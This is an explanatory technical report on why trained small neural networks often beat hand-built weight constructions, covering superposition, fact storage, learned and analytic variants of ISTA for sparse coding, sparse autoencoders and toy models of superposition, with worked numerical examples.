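# Why trained small networks often outperform hand-built ones

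## What does it mean for a trained network to beat a hand-built one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Almost every network in use gets its weights from training, in which a computer starts with random numbers and gradually corrects them using examples of the task. For a small enough task, a person can instead work out the weights from theory. Researchers have tried both methods on a handful of small problems, such as storing facts or adding numbers. The trained weights often do better, sometimes by around a factor of ten for networks of the same size. Part of this difference has a known cause, but another part has no accepted explanation, which is a problem for anyone trying to explain how trained networks work.

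A *construction* is a recipe that sets a network's weights from theory, without gradient descent (the standard training method) or any other general-purpose optimiser. A *trained network* gets its weights from gradient descent on examples. The *gap* is the difference in performance between the two on the same task, and researchers usually state it as a ratio.

### A network small enough to check by hand

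Most of the networks at issue have a single hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result on if it is positive. If the result is negative, the neuron outputs zero. This rule, max(0, z), goes by the name of rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons. The weights going into the hidden neurons form the *encoder*, and the weights coming out form the *decoder*. With one input and two neurons, the whole network is

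f(x) = c₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + c₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂)

A hand-built network can compute the absolute value |x| with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, both biases zero and both output weights 1. For x = 3, its neurons output 3 and 0, which add up to 3. For x = −2, they output 0 and 2, which add up to 2. The network is exact for every number.

Training needs a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the mean squared error: take the difference between output and correct answer on each example, square it, and average. Gradient descent then computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

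new weight = old weight − (learning rate) × (slope of the loss)

If c₁ in the network above starts at 0.5 and we train only that weight on x = 1 and x = −1, the initial outputs are 0.5 and 1. Both should be 1, so the loss is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. The slope of the loss with respect to c₁ is −0.5, so one step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises c₁ to 0.75 and reduces the loss to about 0.031. More steps bring c₁ arbitrarily close to 1.

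Training is less reliable from a random start. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, trained two-neuron networks on ten random samples of |x| between −1 and 1. Only one run in five reached zero error. With ten neurons, all five runs did. Many of these failures come from dead neurons. If a neuron's input is negative on every example, its output is always zero, so small changes to its weights have no effect and gradient descent never updates them. With a randomly drawn weight and bias, a neuron starts out dead on this interval with probability 1/4. A two-neuron network needs both neurons alive to fit |x|, which happens with probability 9/16, so a run fails with probability at least 7/16. This is the "greater than 0.43" in the paper's theorem. It is a lower bound because a run can also get stuck with both neurons alive. Depth makes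 the problem worse. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, trained a ten-layer network, two neurons wide, that could in principle represent |x| exactly. It collapsed to a constant in more than 90% of 1,000 runs.

On this task, at this size, the hand-built network beats the trained one. A trained network is only the best that a particular optimiser found, which may not be the best its architecture can do. *Random Sparse Lifts* (2025) separates the two ideas by width. The approximation number is the smallest width at which good weights exist, and the learning number is the width at which training finds them. For |x|, the approximation number is 2, and the five-run experiments suggest that the learning number is above 2 and no higher than about 10.

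*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) uses the established phrase "theory-to-practice gap" for the difference between an approximation that is theoretically possible and one that anyone can compute from the available data. This report concerns the opposite case, in which training finds better weights than any that people have managed to derive.

### Why people write constructions, and why the weights may be poor

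Many hand-built networks were never meant to compete with trained ones. Some are existence proofs, built to show that a network can do a particular computation. For example, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how to build a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of its input features, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs.

Other constructions give bounds on network size. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks of a certain architecture can produce shapes with any chosen number of holes, but notes that this does not show that gradient descent would reliably find such a network. An engineer can still use the result as a guide to how large an architecture the task needs.

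Building a network by hand can also test whether people understand a trained one. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves, then used the same ideas to write another network's weights by hand. The hand-written neurons responded to curves roughly as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. If the copy had done much worse than the original, the explanation would have been missing something. But good performance alone would not show that the explanation is right, since two networks can solve a task in different ways. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes this point about the AND task, where trained networks need not use the mechanism in the theoretical recipes.

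Neither an existence proof nor a bound requires the best weights at a given size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes the claims that networks can approximate any continuous function, that one can build the approximation piece by piece, and that a modest number of neurons is enough. A designer can establish all three with a network that performs much worse than the best one of the same size.

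One reason a trained network can beat a hand-built one is that the hand-built one may follow a general recipe, which has to work for almost any data set. Shin and Karniadakis prove that a ReLU network with m neurons can fit any m + 1 data points (barring degenerate cases), and that some data sets need that many neurons. Ten points therefore take at most nine neurons. But if the ten points come from |x|, two neurons are enough, and the general recipe uses seven more than necessary.

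Another reason trained networks often do better is that designers of hand-built ones choose weights they can analyse. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct a fact-storing network in which two of the three weight matrices are random. Random weights make proofs easier because standard theorems limit how much random errors can add up. When they replaced the random matrices with ones fitted to the particular facts, the network stored more.

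Proofs can also greatly understate how good a construction is. The guarantee for an older construction falls short of the theoretical optimum by a factor of log¹¹F for F facts, which is over a billion at a thousand facts (ignoring constants). In Garcia and colleagues' experiments, the older construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as their best one, which is a large gap but far smaller than a billion. Finding out how good a construction is therefore requires building and running it.

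### Sparse features, superposition and interference

Most tasks used to compare trained and hand-built networks involve *features*, which are input variables or concepts that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A feature is *sparse* if it is usually zero. The French feature is sparse because most texts are not in French.

Sparsity allows a network to represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. Superposition causes *interference*, where one active feature causes an error in the output for another because the two share neurons or directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through, with three features in two dimensions.

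A network can store three features in a plane by assigning each one an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, with the arrows 120° apart. It multiplies each arrow by its feature's value and adds the results, which gives a single point. To read a feature back, it measures how far that point lies along the feature's arrow and applies a ReLU. The overlap between any two arrows is the cosine of 120°, or −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the three readings before the ReLU are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The last two are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative. The network returns 0.8, 0 and 0, which are the original values.

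The network makes errors when more than one feature is active at once. If the first two both equal 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network returns half of each true value. If all three equal 1, the arrows cancel and the point lands at the centre, as it does when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

The overlapping arrangement, called superposition, works better when features are sparse, because they then rarely coincide. Suppose each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error, summed over the three features, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Storing two features perfectly and always outputting zero for the third gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, the overlapping arrangement has an error of about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the alternative, which makes it roughly thirteen times better. At p = 0.5, it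 is slightly worse.

So far the network only stores features and reads them back. In *computation in superposition*, a layer computes more non-linear functions of sparse features than it has neurons, as in the AND task above. Interference then affects the computed results as well as the stored values.

### How to compare them fairly

A comparison is cleanest when both networks have the same architecture and are scored with the same loss. The loss is easy to overlook, but it can change what a network learns. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with fewer neurons than its 100 features, trained under different losses. With squared error, it learned half the features perfectly and did not learn the rest, while a loss that takes the fourth power of each error led it to learn all 100 about equally well.

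Suppose one network has errors of 0 and 1 on two features, while another has errors of 0.8 on both. The first has the lower mean squared error, 0.5 against 0.64. If we average the fourth powers of the errors instead, the second does better, with about 0.41 against 0.5. A hand-built network that spreads errors evenly will therefore lose to a trained one under squared error, even if it is excellent by the standard its designer had in mind.

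A low average error rate can also hide failures on almost every input. Suppose a layer computes a million outputs for every input and gets each wrong with a probability of one in 100,000. A typical input then has about ten wrong outputs, and almost no input comes out entirely right. *The Ball and the Box* gives a far more extreme case, a layer with an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ that still fails on most inputs. A proof that every output is right on most inputs therefore uses a different measure of success from an experiment that reports average loss.

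For networks that store facts, the number of facts stored is a more natural measure than loss. Garcia and colleagues represent each question and candidate answer as a list of numbers. The network turns the question into an output, which determines a score for each candidate. The network has stored the fact if the right answer scores higher than every other. One can then fix the network's size and count how many facts each method stores at 100% accuracy, or at a lower bar such as 90%, or fix the number of facts and the accuracy and compare how many parameters each method needs. The second comparison requires a rule for counting parameters, such as whether a weight that appears in two places counts once or twice. By that measure, Garcia and colleagues' best construction needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained network.

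The size of a trained network's advantage over a hand-built one depends on which quantity is compared. For example, if capacity grows with the square of the width, a hand-built network that stores one-ninth as many facts as a trained network of the same width would need to be three times as wide to match its capacity.

### Constant gaps and growing gaps

A single ratio also doesn't show how the gap changes with size. Capacity often follows a law of the form facts = c × width^k, where the *exponent* k sets how fast capacity grows and the *prefactor* c is a constant multiplier. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the trained network stores 2 × width² facts, Construction A stores 0.2 × width² (the same exponent with a tenth of the prefactor), and Construction B stores 2 × width^1.5 (the same prefactor with a lower exponent).

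| Width | Trained | Construction A | Gap to A | Construction B | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 | 51 | 10× | 128 | 4× |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10× | 2,000 | 10× |
| 10,000 | 200,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 10× | 2,000,000 | 100× |

Construction B falls further behind the trained network as width increases, and construction A does not. A test at a single width would miss this, since the two perform equally well at width 100 and B performs better at width 16. A constant gap suggests that a construction uses its neurons in broadly the right way but wastes a fixed share of them, while a growing gap suggests that it lacks something the trained network has. Neither inference is certain, especially when the measurements cover a narrow range of widths.

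Theorems usually establish a growth rate and leave out the constant factor. Garcia and colleagues prove that the number of parameters their basic construction needs is proportional to F log F for F facts, which is the best possible growth rate. Two kinds of network can share this growth rate even if one needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as the other.

### What counts as hand-built

A closed formula for the weights clearly counts as a construction, while gradient descent on all the weights clearly does not. Many methods in between are disputed. Most people accept greedy procedures, which set weights one at a time by a simple rule without revising them, and least squares, which finds the weights that minimise the total squared error. For example, the rules of one open challenge on memorising facts allow both but bar gradient descent and other generic optimisers.

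Least squares is hard to classify as hand-building or training because it is an optimisation. If the two hidden neurons of the |x| network are fixed, least squares finds the best output weights for ten data points by solving two linear equations. Gradient descent on the same problem gradually approaches the same answer, so identical weights would count as hand-built or trained depending on how someone arrived at them. Garcia and colleagues describe their best construction as closed-form, although it fits each weight matrix by least squares. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) goes further by defining the ideal output for each fact as the solution of a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem in which any local optimum is also global. One could object to calling this hand-built, or defend the label because the designer still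 had to know which problem to solve.

The lenient view seems right to me in spirit but hard to turn into a rule.

The ban on optimisers exists because a general optimiser applied to every weight can find a good network without anyone learning why it is good. Fitting one layer by least squares and setting the rest by theory leaves much less unexplained. But a designer who uses a solver for one layer after another ends up close to training the network, and there is no agreed point at which hand-building becomes training.

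One way to avoid the dispute is to use an openly *hybrid network*, in which a construction sets some of the weights and training sets the rest. If a hand-built encoder with a trained decoder does nearly as well as a fully trained network, the construction's weakness was mostly in its decoder. Such experiments help separate the causes of the gap, such as poorly chosen output weights or a mismatched loss. The *unexplained gap* is what remains after designers have corrected the construction for every known cause. Its size depends on which methods count as hand-building, because a construction that may use least squares will usually leave a smaller gap than one that may not.

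## Why did learned weights beat the standard algorithm in sparse coding, and could theory match them?

Sparse coding is the task of recovering a long list of numbers x, most of them zero, from a shorter list y = Ax, where A is a matrix called the dictionary. In 2010 a trained network beat the standard algorithm for this task by a wide margin. By 2019 theorists could calculate nearly all of the network's weights, and the calculated weights performed as well as the trained ones on synthetic data.

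Each column of A is a direction, and y is the sum of the columns weighted by the entries of x. Recovering x from y is therefore the same task as reading features out of superposition, with x as the list of feature values. If x has 500 entries and y has 250, infinitely many choices of x give the same y, and the aim is to find a sparse one.

### The standard algorithm

The usual way to make that aim precise is a problem called the Lasso, which asks for the x that minimises

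½‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term is the squared mismatch between y and Ax. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of x, so a larger λ gives a sparser answer. The *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA) solves the Lasso by repeating one update:

new x = soft(x + (1/L)·Aᵀ(y − Ax), λ/L)

The difference y − Ax is the part of y that the current guess leaves unexplained, and multiplying it by Aᵀ measures how well each column matches that part. L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, and dividing by it keeps the step small enough to be safe for every input. The soft threshold, soft(v, θ), moves v towards zero by θ, or returns zero if v is within θ of zero. Two ReLUs can compute it, since soft(v, θ) = max(0, v − θ) − max(0, −v − θ).

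The three arrows at 120° from the superposition example make a dictionary with three columns in two dimensions, for which L = 1.5. Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1, so y is the first arrow. With λ = 0.15, the threshold is 0.1. From a starting guess of (0, 0, 0), the matches with the three columns are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.667, −0.333 and −0.333, and the soft threshold shrinks these to 0.567, −0.233 and −0.233.

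The first step finds the right feature along with two wrong ones. Each later step shrinks the wrong entries by only 0.033, so they don't reach zero until the eighth step. The first entry then climbs towards 0.85. It never reaches 1 because the λ penalty pulls every active entry towards zero.

### From algorithm to network

Collecting terms turns the ISTA update into

new x = soft(W₁y + W₂x, θ), with W₁ = Aᵀ/L, W₂ = I − AᵀA/L and θ = λ/L

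Each step is one layer of a neural network, so stopping after 16 steps gives a 16-layer network in which every layer also receives y. Turning an algorithm into a network this way is called *unrolling*. The off-diagonal entries of W₂ let an active feature suppress others whose columns overlap with its own. Unrolled ISTA is a hand-built network because all its weights come from a formula.

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept this architecture but trained W₁, W₂ and the thresholds by gradient descent, using the same matrices in every layer. They called the result LISTA (learned ISTA). The inputs were 10×10-pixel patches of natural images, and the targets were Lasso solutions from a slower solver. They compared LISTA with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that adds momentum (part of the previous step) to each update. The table gives the squared error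 against the Lasso solution for two dictionary sizes.

| Method | 100 columns | 400 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder with a single pass | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |

FISTA needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA with the smaller dictionary, and 35 with the larger one. The saving in computation is somewhat smaller, because a LISTA step multiplies by a larger matrix when the dictionary has more columns than y has entries. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that LISTA needs one or two orders of magnitude fewer steps than plain ISTA for the same accuracy.

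Gregor and LeCun admitted that beating ISTA at its own task looked like "wishful thinking". Their explanation was that ISTA has to work for every possible input, while LISTA only has to work for inputs that resemble its training examples. ISTA's generality is a weakness here, as it is for general recipes that fit points from |x|.

Part of the advantage comes from ISTA's steps being too short. Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, point out that L is set by the worst case over all the columns. Once the guess is zero outside a few columns, only those columns matter, and a longer step is safe. For a random dictionary with 500 columns in 250 dimensions and a tenth of the columns active, their formula allows steps nearly three times as long. In the three-arrow example, the safe step grows from 2/3 to 1 once the wrong entries are zero, and a single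 step of that length lands exactly on 0.85. When the team trained only the step sizes of a network, the network learned longer steps in the layers where the guess was sparser.

### What good weights must look like

A trained LISTA of the size that later papers tested has millions of weights, and in 2010 nobody could say what they should be. Chen and colleagues found a constraint on them by asking what happens when the guess is already right. The next layer must then leave it alone. Since y = Ax, the layer computes soft(W₁Ax + W₂x, θ), which can equal x for every sparse x only if W₁A + W₂ is the identity matrix and θ is zero. They proved that any LISTA whose error vanishes as layers are added must approach these values:

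W₂ → I − W₁A and θ → 0

They then trained an ordinary LISTA, with no such constraint, and measured its weights. The deeper layers did satisfy the relation more and more closely. Building it in from the start, which they call weight coupling, removes one of the two matrices and leaves

new x = soft(x + Wᵀ(y − Ax), θ)

This is ISTA with a free matrix W in place of A/L and a threshold that can differ between layers. The coupled network's final output was as accurate as the uncoupled network's, and its intermediate layers were more accurate.

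The same paper proved that suitable weights make the error fall by at least a constant factor at every layer, which is called linear convergence. Halving the remaining error therefore takes only a fixed number of extra layers. ISTA generally converges at a rate of 1/k after k steps, so halving its remaining error requires about doubling the total number of steps.

The thresholds account for some of this difference. With a fixed λ, ISTA trades speed against accuracy. A large λ removes wrong entries quickly but leaves a biased answer, and a small λ gives an accurate answer slowly. A threshold that starts large and shrinks avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues tested this by running ISTA with a hand-written rule that halves λ whenever progress slows. The rule removed the trade-off, but the network with trained matrices was still much faster, so the rest of the difference had to come from the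 matrix.

### Calculating the matrix

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, showed that the matrix needs no training data. Their network, analytic LISTA, uses one matrix W in every layer and trains two numbers per layer, a step size γ and a threshold θ:

new x = soft(x + γWᵀ(y − Ax), θ)

The matrix is the solution of

minimise ‖WᵀA‖²_F subject to wᵢᵀaᵢ = 1 for every i

Here wᵢ and aᵢ are the i-th columns of W and A, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all entries. The product wᵢᵀaⱼ is the response of feature i's detector to feature j. The constraint fixes each detector's response to its own feature at 1. The minimisation then makes interference, the detector's total squared response to all other features, as small as possible.

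Liu and colleagues treat this as a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. But each column can be solved for separately, and Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a closed formula for the same minimisation:

wᵢ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ / (aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ)

The matrix therefore counts as hand-built even under a strict definition, but ALISTA as a whole is a hybrid because its step sizes and thresholds are still trained.

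Liu and colleagues compared 16-layer networks on a random dictionary with 500 columns in 250 dimensions, and about 50 entries of x were nonzero. The last column below gives the number of trained parameters at this size.

| Network | Where the matrices come from | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA | Training, without coupling | about 4 million |
| Coupled LISTA | Training, one per layer | about 2 million |
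| Tied LISTA | Training, one for all layers | about 125,000 |
| ALISTA | Calculation from A | 32 |

Without noise, plain LISTA was clearly the worst of the four networks. The other three performed about equally well, and ALISTA had the lowest error at the final layer. With three levels of added noise, ALISTA still performed about as well as the other two. It took about six minutes to train, compared with an hour and a half for coupled LISTA.

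The comparison with tied LISTA is the most informative because the two networks have the same form. Training could therefore have found the calculated matrix, and any shortfall in the trained network must come from the training rather than the architecture. On this task, training did not find a better matrix, possibly because none exists.

Liu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, no choice of weights makes the error fall faster than linearly, except on a small fraction of inputs. The calculated weights therefore have the best possible kind of convergence. The proof doesn't rule out a better constant factor, but the experiments gave no sign of one.

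For the three-arrow dictionary, the formula gives W = A, and the largest interference between two features, called the generalised coherence μ̃, is 1/2. In the theory, each threshold is μ̃ times the largest error that could remain. If features are at most 1 in size, the first threshold is 0.5. With the simplest step size, 1, the first layer turns the matches 1, −0.5 and −0.5 into 0.5, 0 and 0. The second layer has a threshold of 0.25 and raises the first entry to 0.75. The error halves at every layer and is about 0.004 after eight layers. ISTA took eight steps to remove the wrong entries, and its first entry was then still 0.2 short.

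### The numbers that still came from data

In practice, a designer doesn't know the largest error that could remain at each layer, so ALISTA learns its thresholds. As the theory predicts, the learned step sizes stayed within a bounded range, and the ratio of threshold to step size followed the largest remaining error on the test set.

Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020), in *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*, also note that step sizes and thresholds trained for the average input are often poor for a particular one. Theory had left both open, and they added a small trained recurrent network that chooses them for each input as the calculation proceeds. This improved recovery, and the improvement grew as y became shorter relative to x.

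The next step was to write formulas for these numbers too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA*, designed a network called HyperLISTA that calculates its thresholds as it runs. It estimates the remaining error from y − Ax and multiplies the estimate by the coherence and a constant. Similar rules set the amount of momentum and the number of large entries that skip the threshold. Only three constants remain for the whole network, and a grid search, which tries many combinations, found better values for them than gradient descent did.

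HyperLISTA had the lowest error of the networks they tested, including Behrens and colleagues'. It kept its lead without retuning when they changed the sparsity of x, doubled the typical size of its entries or added noise. ALISTA did worse in these experiments than in its original paper. They attribute this to a limited training set of 51,200 examples, even though ALISTA has only 32 trained numbers.

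HyperLISTA's win came partly from momentum and input-dependent thresholds, which plain LISTA lacks, so theory improved the algorithm as well as the weights. Still, HyperLISTA has only three constants to tune, so training can explain very little of its performance. That is why the approach also interests people who want to design mechanisms by hand.

### What the match depends on

Everything so far assumes that the designer knows the dictionary A. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the real dictionary differs slightly from the expected one, adding random errors up to about a third or half as large as its typical entries. ALISTA and tied LISTA both did worse than FISTA, which uses whatever dictionary it is given, even though their training data included perturbed dictionaries. A modified ALISTA that recalculates W for each perturbed dictionary outperformed FISTA within the range of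 errors it had trained on.

The guarantees also require x to be very sparse. The proof of linear convergence needs fewer than (1 + 1/μ̃)/2 nonzero entries. Borobia and colleagues prove a form of the Welch bound, a lower limit on interference, which implies that μ̃ is at least 0.045 for 500 columns in 250 dimensions. The guarantee therefore covers at most 11 nonzero entries, while the experiments used about 50. Only the experiments, and no proof, show that the calculated matrix works with that many nonzero entries.

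The match between theory and learned weights can disappear when the target changes. Liu and colleagues scored their networks on how close they came to the true x. Ablin and colleagues trained networks to minimise the Lasso objective, whose solution differs slightly from the true x, as 0.85 differs from 1 in the example above. They proved that if a coupled network converges to the Lasso solution for every input, its deep layers must go back to using the original matrix A with a suitable step size. ALISTA's matrix is generally not proportional to A, and ALISTA failed to converge in their experiments.

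Their own network kept A and trained only the step sizes. It did best when λ was large and the solutions were very sparse, but the fully trained LISTA did better when λ was small. Less sparse solutions leave less room for longer steps, and training the matrix can still give an advantage that neither simple formula captures.

Real images are harder still because they are only approximately sparse in any dictionary. Chen, Liu and colleagues warn that both HyperLISTA and ALISTA may do poorly on them. Trained matrices have done well on such images. In the 2018 experiments, with 60% as many measurements as pixels, LISTA reconstructed images with a signal-to-noise score of 36.0 decibels, compared with 33.2 for a classical iterative solver. Coupling and a modified threshold raised LISTA's score to 36.4.

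These direct comparisons date from 2018 to 2021. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) still credits ALISTA with exponential (also called linear) convergence and fewer trained parameters than LISTA, provided that training uses the true x as its target. It also notes that LISTA trained its matrices because its original setting did not assume a known, fixed dictionary.

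### What a single pass cannot do

Researchers now also use sparse coding to study language models. They train a network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to split a model's internal activations into sparse features. Its encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function such as ReLU, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the resulting features. The encoder has no second step in which one feature could suppress another, so it resembles the single-pass encoder in the first row of Gregor and LeCun's table.

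The three arrows show why one pass is not enough. Suppose features are either 0 or 1 and at most two are active at once. Feature 1's neuron computes max(0, w·y + b), and it should output 1 whenever feature 1 is active. Adding feature 2 or feature 3 must not change that output, so w must be perpendicular to the second and third arrows. But the first arrow is minus the sum of the other two, so w is perpendicular to it too. The neuron then gives the same output for every input and can't detect feature 1.

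A solver that finds the non-negative x with the smallest sum satisfying Ax = y recovers every one of these inputs exactly, so y contains enough information to recover them, but the single pass cannot extract it.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that when features outnumber dimensions and two or more features can be active at once, a one-pass encoder must fall short of the best sparse code on some inputs, even where exact recovery is possible. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap because the encoder learns a general solution once, in training, instead of solving the problem afresh for each input. The theorem concerns performance across all sufficiently sparse inputs, so an encoder can still do well on a narrower set.

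Deeper encoders and solvers that optimise the code for each input both recovered the true codes substantially better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) encoders, with little extra computation. On activations from the language model GPT-2, deeper encoders also produced features that were easier to interpret.

In Gregor and LeCun's tests on image patches, seven steps of LISTA had about a sixth of the single-pass encoder's error with 100 columns, and about a third with 400. All of these encoders are trained, so the improvement comes from the extra steps. Theory also predicts a disadvantage for purely linear decoders. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features to read back every combination, while sparse optimisation can do so with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

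Imperfect training can widen the gap further. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough to return the best code for each activation and trained well enough to do so. More training data can help only with the second requirement.

One remedy is to make a quick first estimate with a learned encoder and then improve it with an iterative solver. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) does this for a model with several layers of sparse codes that must agree with one another. The encoder is structured like LISTA, with a trained matrix and a few shrinkage stages for each layer, but it doesn't use the mismatch between layers. The iterative solver then corrects for that mismatch.

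## When features are only stored, does training find better arrangements than theory?

In sparse coding, the designer knows the dictionary, and the network only has to read the features back. To build a network that stores features, the designer also has to choose the directions to store them in. When there are many features and all are equally common, hand-chosen directions work as well as trained ones. With only a handful of features, arrangements derived from theory are better than those found in many training runs.

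### The toy model

The standard test case comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. The network compresses n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the arrow for feature i. W stores the features and Wᵀ reads them back, as in the example with three arrows at 120°, where n = 3, m = 2 and b = 0. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts W and b to minimise a squared error that can weight some features more than others.

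Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network learned an arrangement that depended on how sparse the features were. When features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Larger networks, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, arranged the features in many small groups: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45°). Groups often lay at right angles to one another, so they didn't interfere. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other spread out over a sphere.

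### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and non-neighbouring ones 144° apart. For arrows of length 1, the overlaps are cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings are 1 for the feature itself, 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the two neighbours' readings at 0.309.

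A negative bias can remove small positive readings, but it also lowers the correct one. Longer arrows make up for this. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated that the best combination for inputs with exactly one active feature is a length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282. The table compares the outputs of the two pentagons.

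| Pentagon | Value of feature 1 | Output for feature 1 | Output for each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, no bias | 1 | 1 | 0.309 |
| Length 1, no bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.155 |
| Best length and bias | 1 | 1.088 | 0.141 |
| Best length and bias | 0.5 | 0.403 | 0 |

The adjusted pentagon distorts the active feature slightly, but its neighbours stay at zero until that feature exceeds about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues' loss formula gives an expected squared error, summed over the five features, of 0.0637 for the plain pentagon and 0.0158 for the adjusted one. A square that stores four features perfectly and always outputs 0.1 for the fifth has an error of 0.0567. A designer who correctly chose the pentagon but left out the bias would therefore get a larger error than one who stored only four features.

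### Where training settles for less

Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, meaning that its slope is zero with respect to every weight. Gradient descent can stall at such a point even if better weights exist elsewhere. For six features in two dimensions, their formula gives these losses:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Square, two features ignored | 0.111 |
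| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, constant output of 1/12 for the sixth | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 |

As networks trained on this task, their loss fell in steps, and the plateaus between the steps matched the values calculated from theory. But in these runs no network moved from a pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is 22% lower than that of the better pentagon. Some sequences of plateaus ended at a square with one or two corners missing. At a missing corner, the bias is so negative that the output is always zero, which blocks learning in the same way as a dead neuron.

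Chen and colleagues started one set of runs close to a square to make the plateaus easier to see, so these results don't show how often ordinary training fails. Elhage and colleagues used ordinary starts and still found two-dimensional models much harder to train than three-dimensional ones, so they had to fit each model several times and keep the best result. As with |x|, a solution built from a formula can be better than the result of a single training run at this size.

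A hand-picked set of candidates can also be incomplete. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues compared three options: store only the first, store only the second, or store both as opposite arrows. Shi and colleagues describe a later calculation by Tom McGrath, for a version without biases, that found a fourth option: the best weights can point both features in the same direction when both are important and often active. Shi and colleagues also stress that the original diagrams of trained networks show the solutions training reached, which need not be the best ones.

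### The Welch bound and what it leaves out

For larger networks, nobody can list every arrangement, but a theorem limits how good any of them can be. The *Welch bound* applies to n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions. Ignoring signs, the largest overlap between two arrows is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.03. Some pair must overlap by at least that much, however carefully anyone places the arrows.

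A related bound is that the sum of the squared overlaps, counting each pair in both orders, is at least n(n − m)/m. The matrix of overlaps, WᵀW, has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries, is smallest when those m are equal, so it is at least n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves n(n − m)/m.

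For five arrows in a plane, the minimum total is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it. But the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.809, above the lower bound of 0.612. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that only *equiangular tight frames* reach that bound. These arrangements cover the space evenly, and every pair overlaps by the same amount, as in the three arrows at 120°.

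Neither bound takes the ReLU or the bias into account. Squaring an overlap removes its sign, so the total includes negative overlaps even though the ReLU sets those readings to zero when one feature is active. These overlaps, between non-neighbouring arrows, make up 87% of the pentagon's total. The bias helped to cut the pentagon's loss to a quarter without changing any angle. The total is also a limit only for a decoder that reads along the stored arrows. Shi and colleagues show that an independently chosen linear decoder could reduce the corresponding error for the pentagon from 7.5 to 3.

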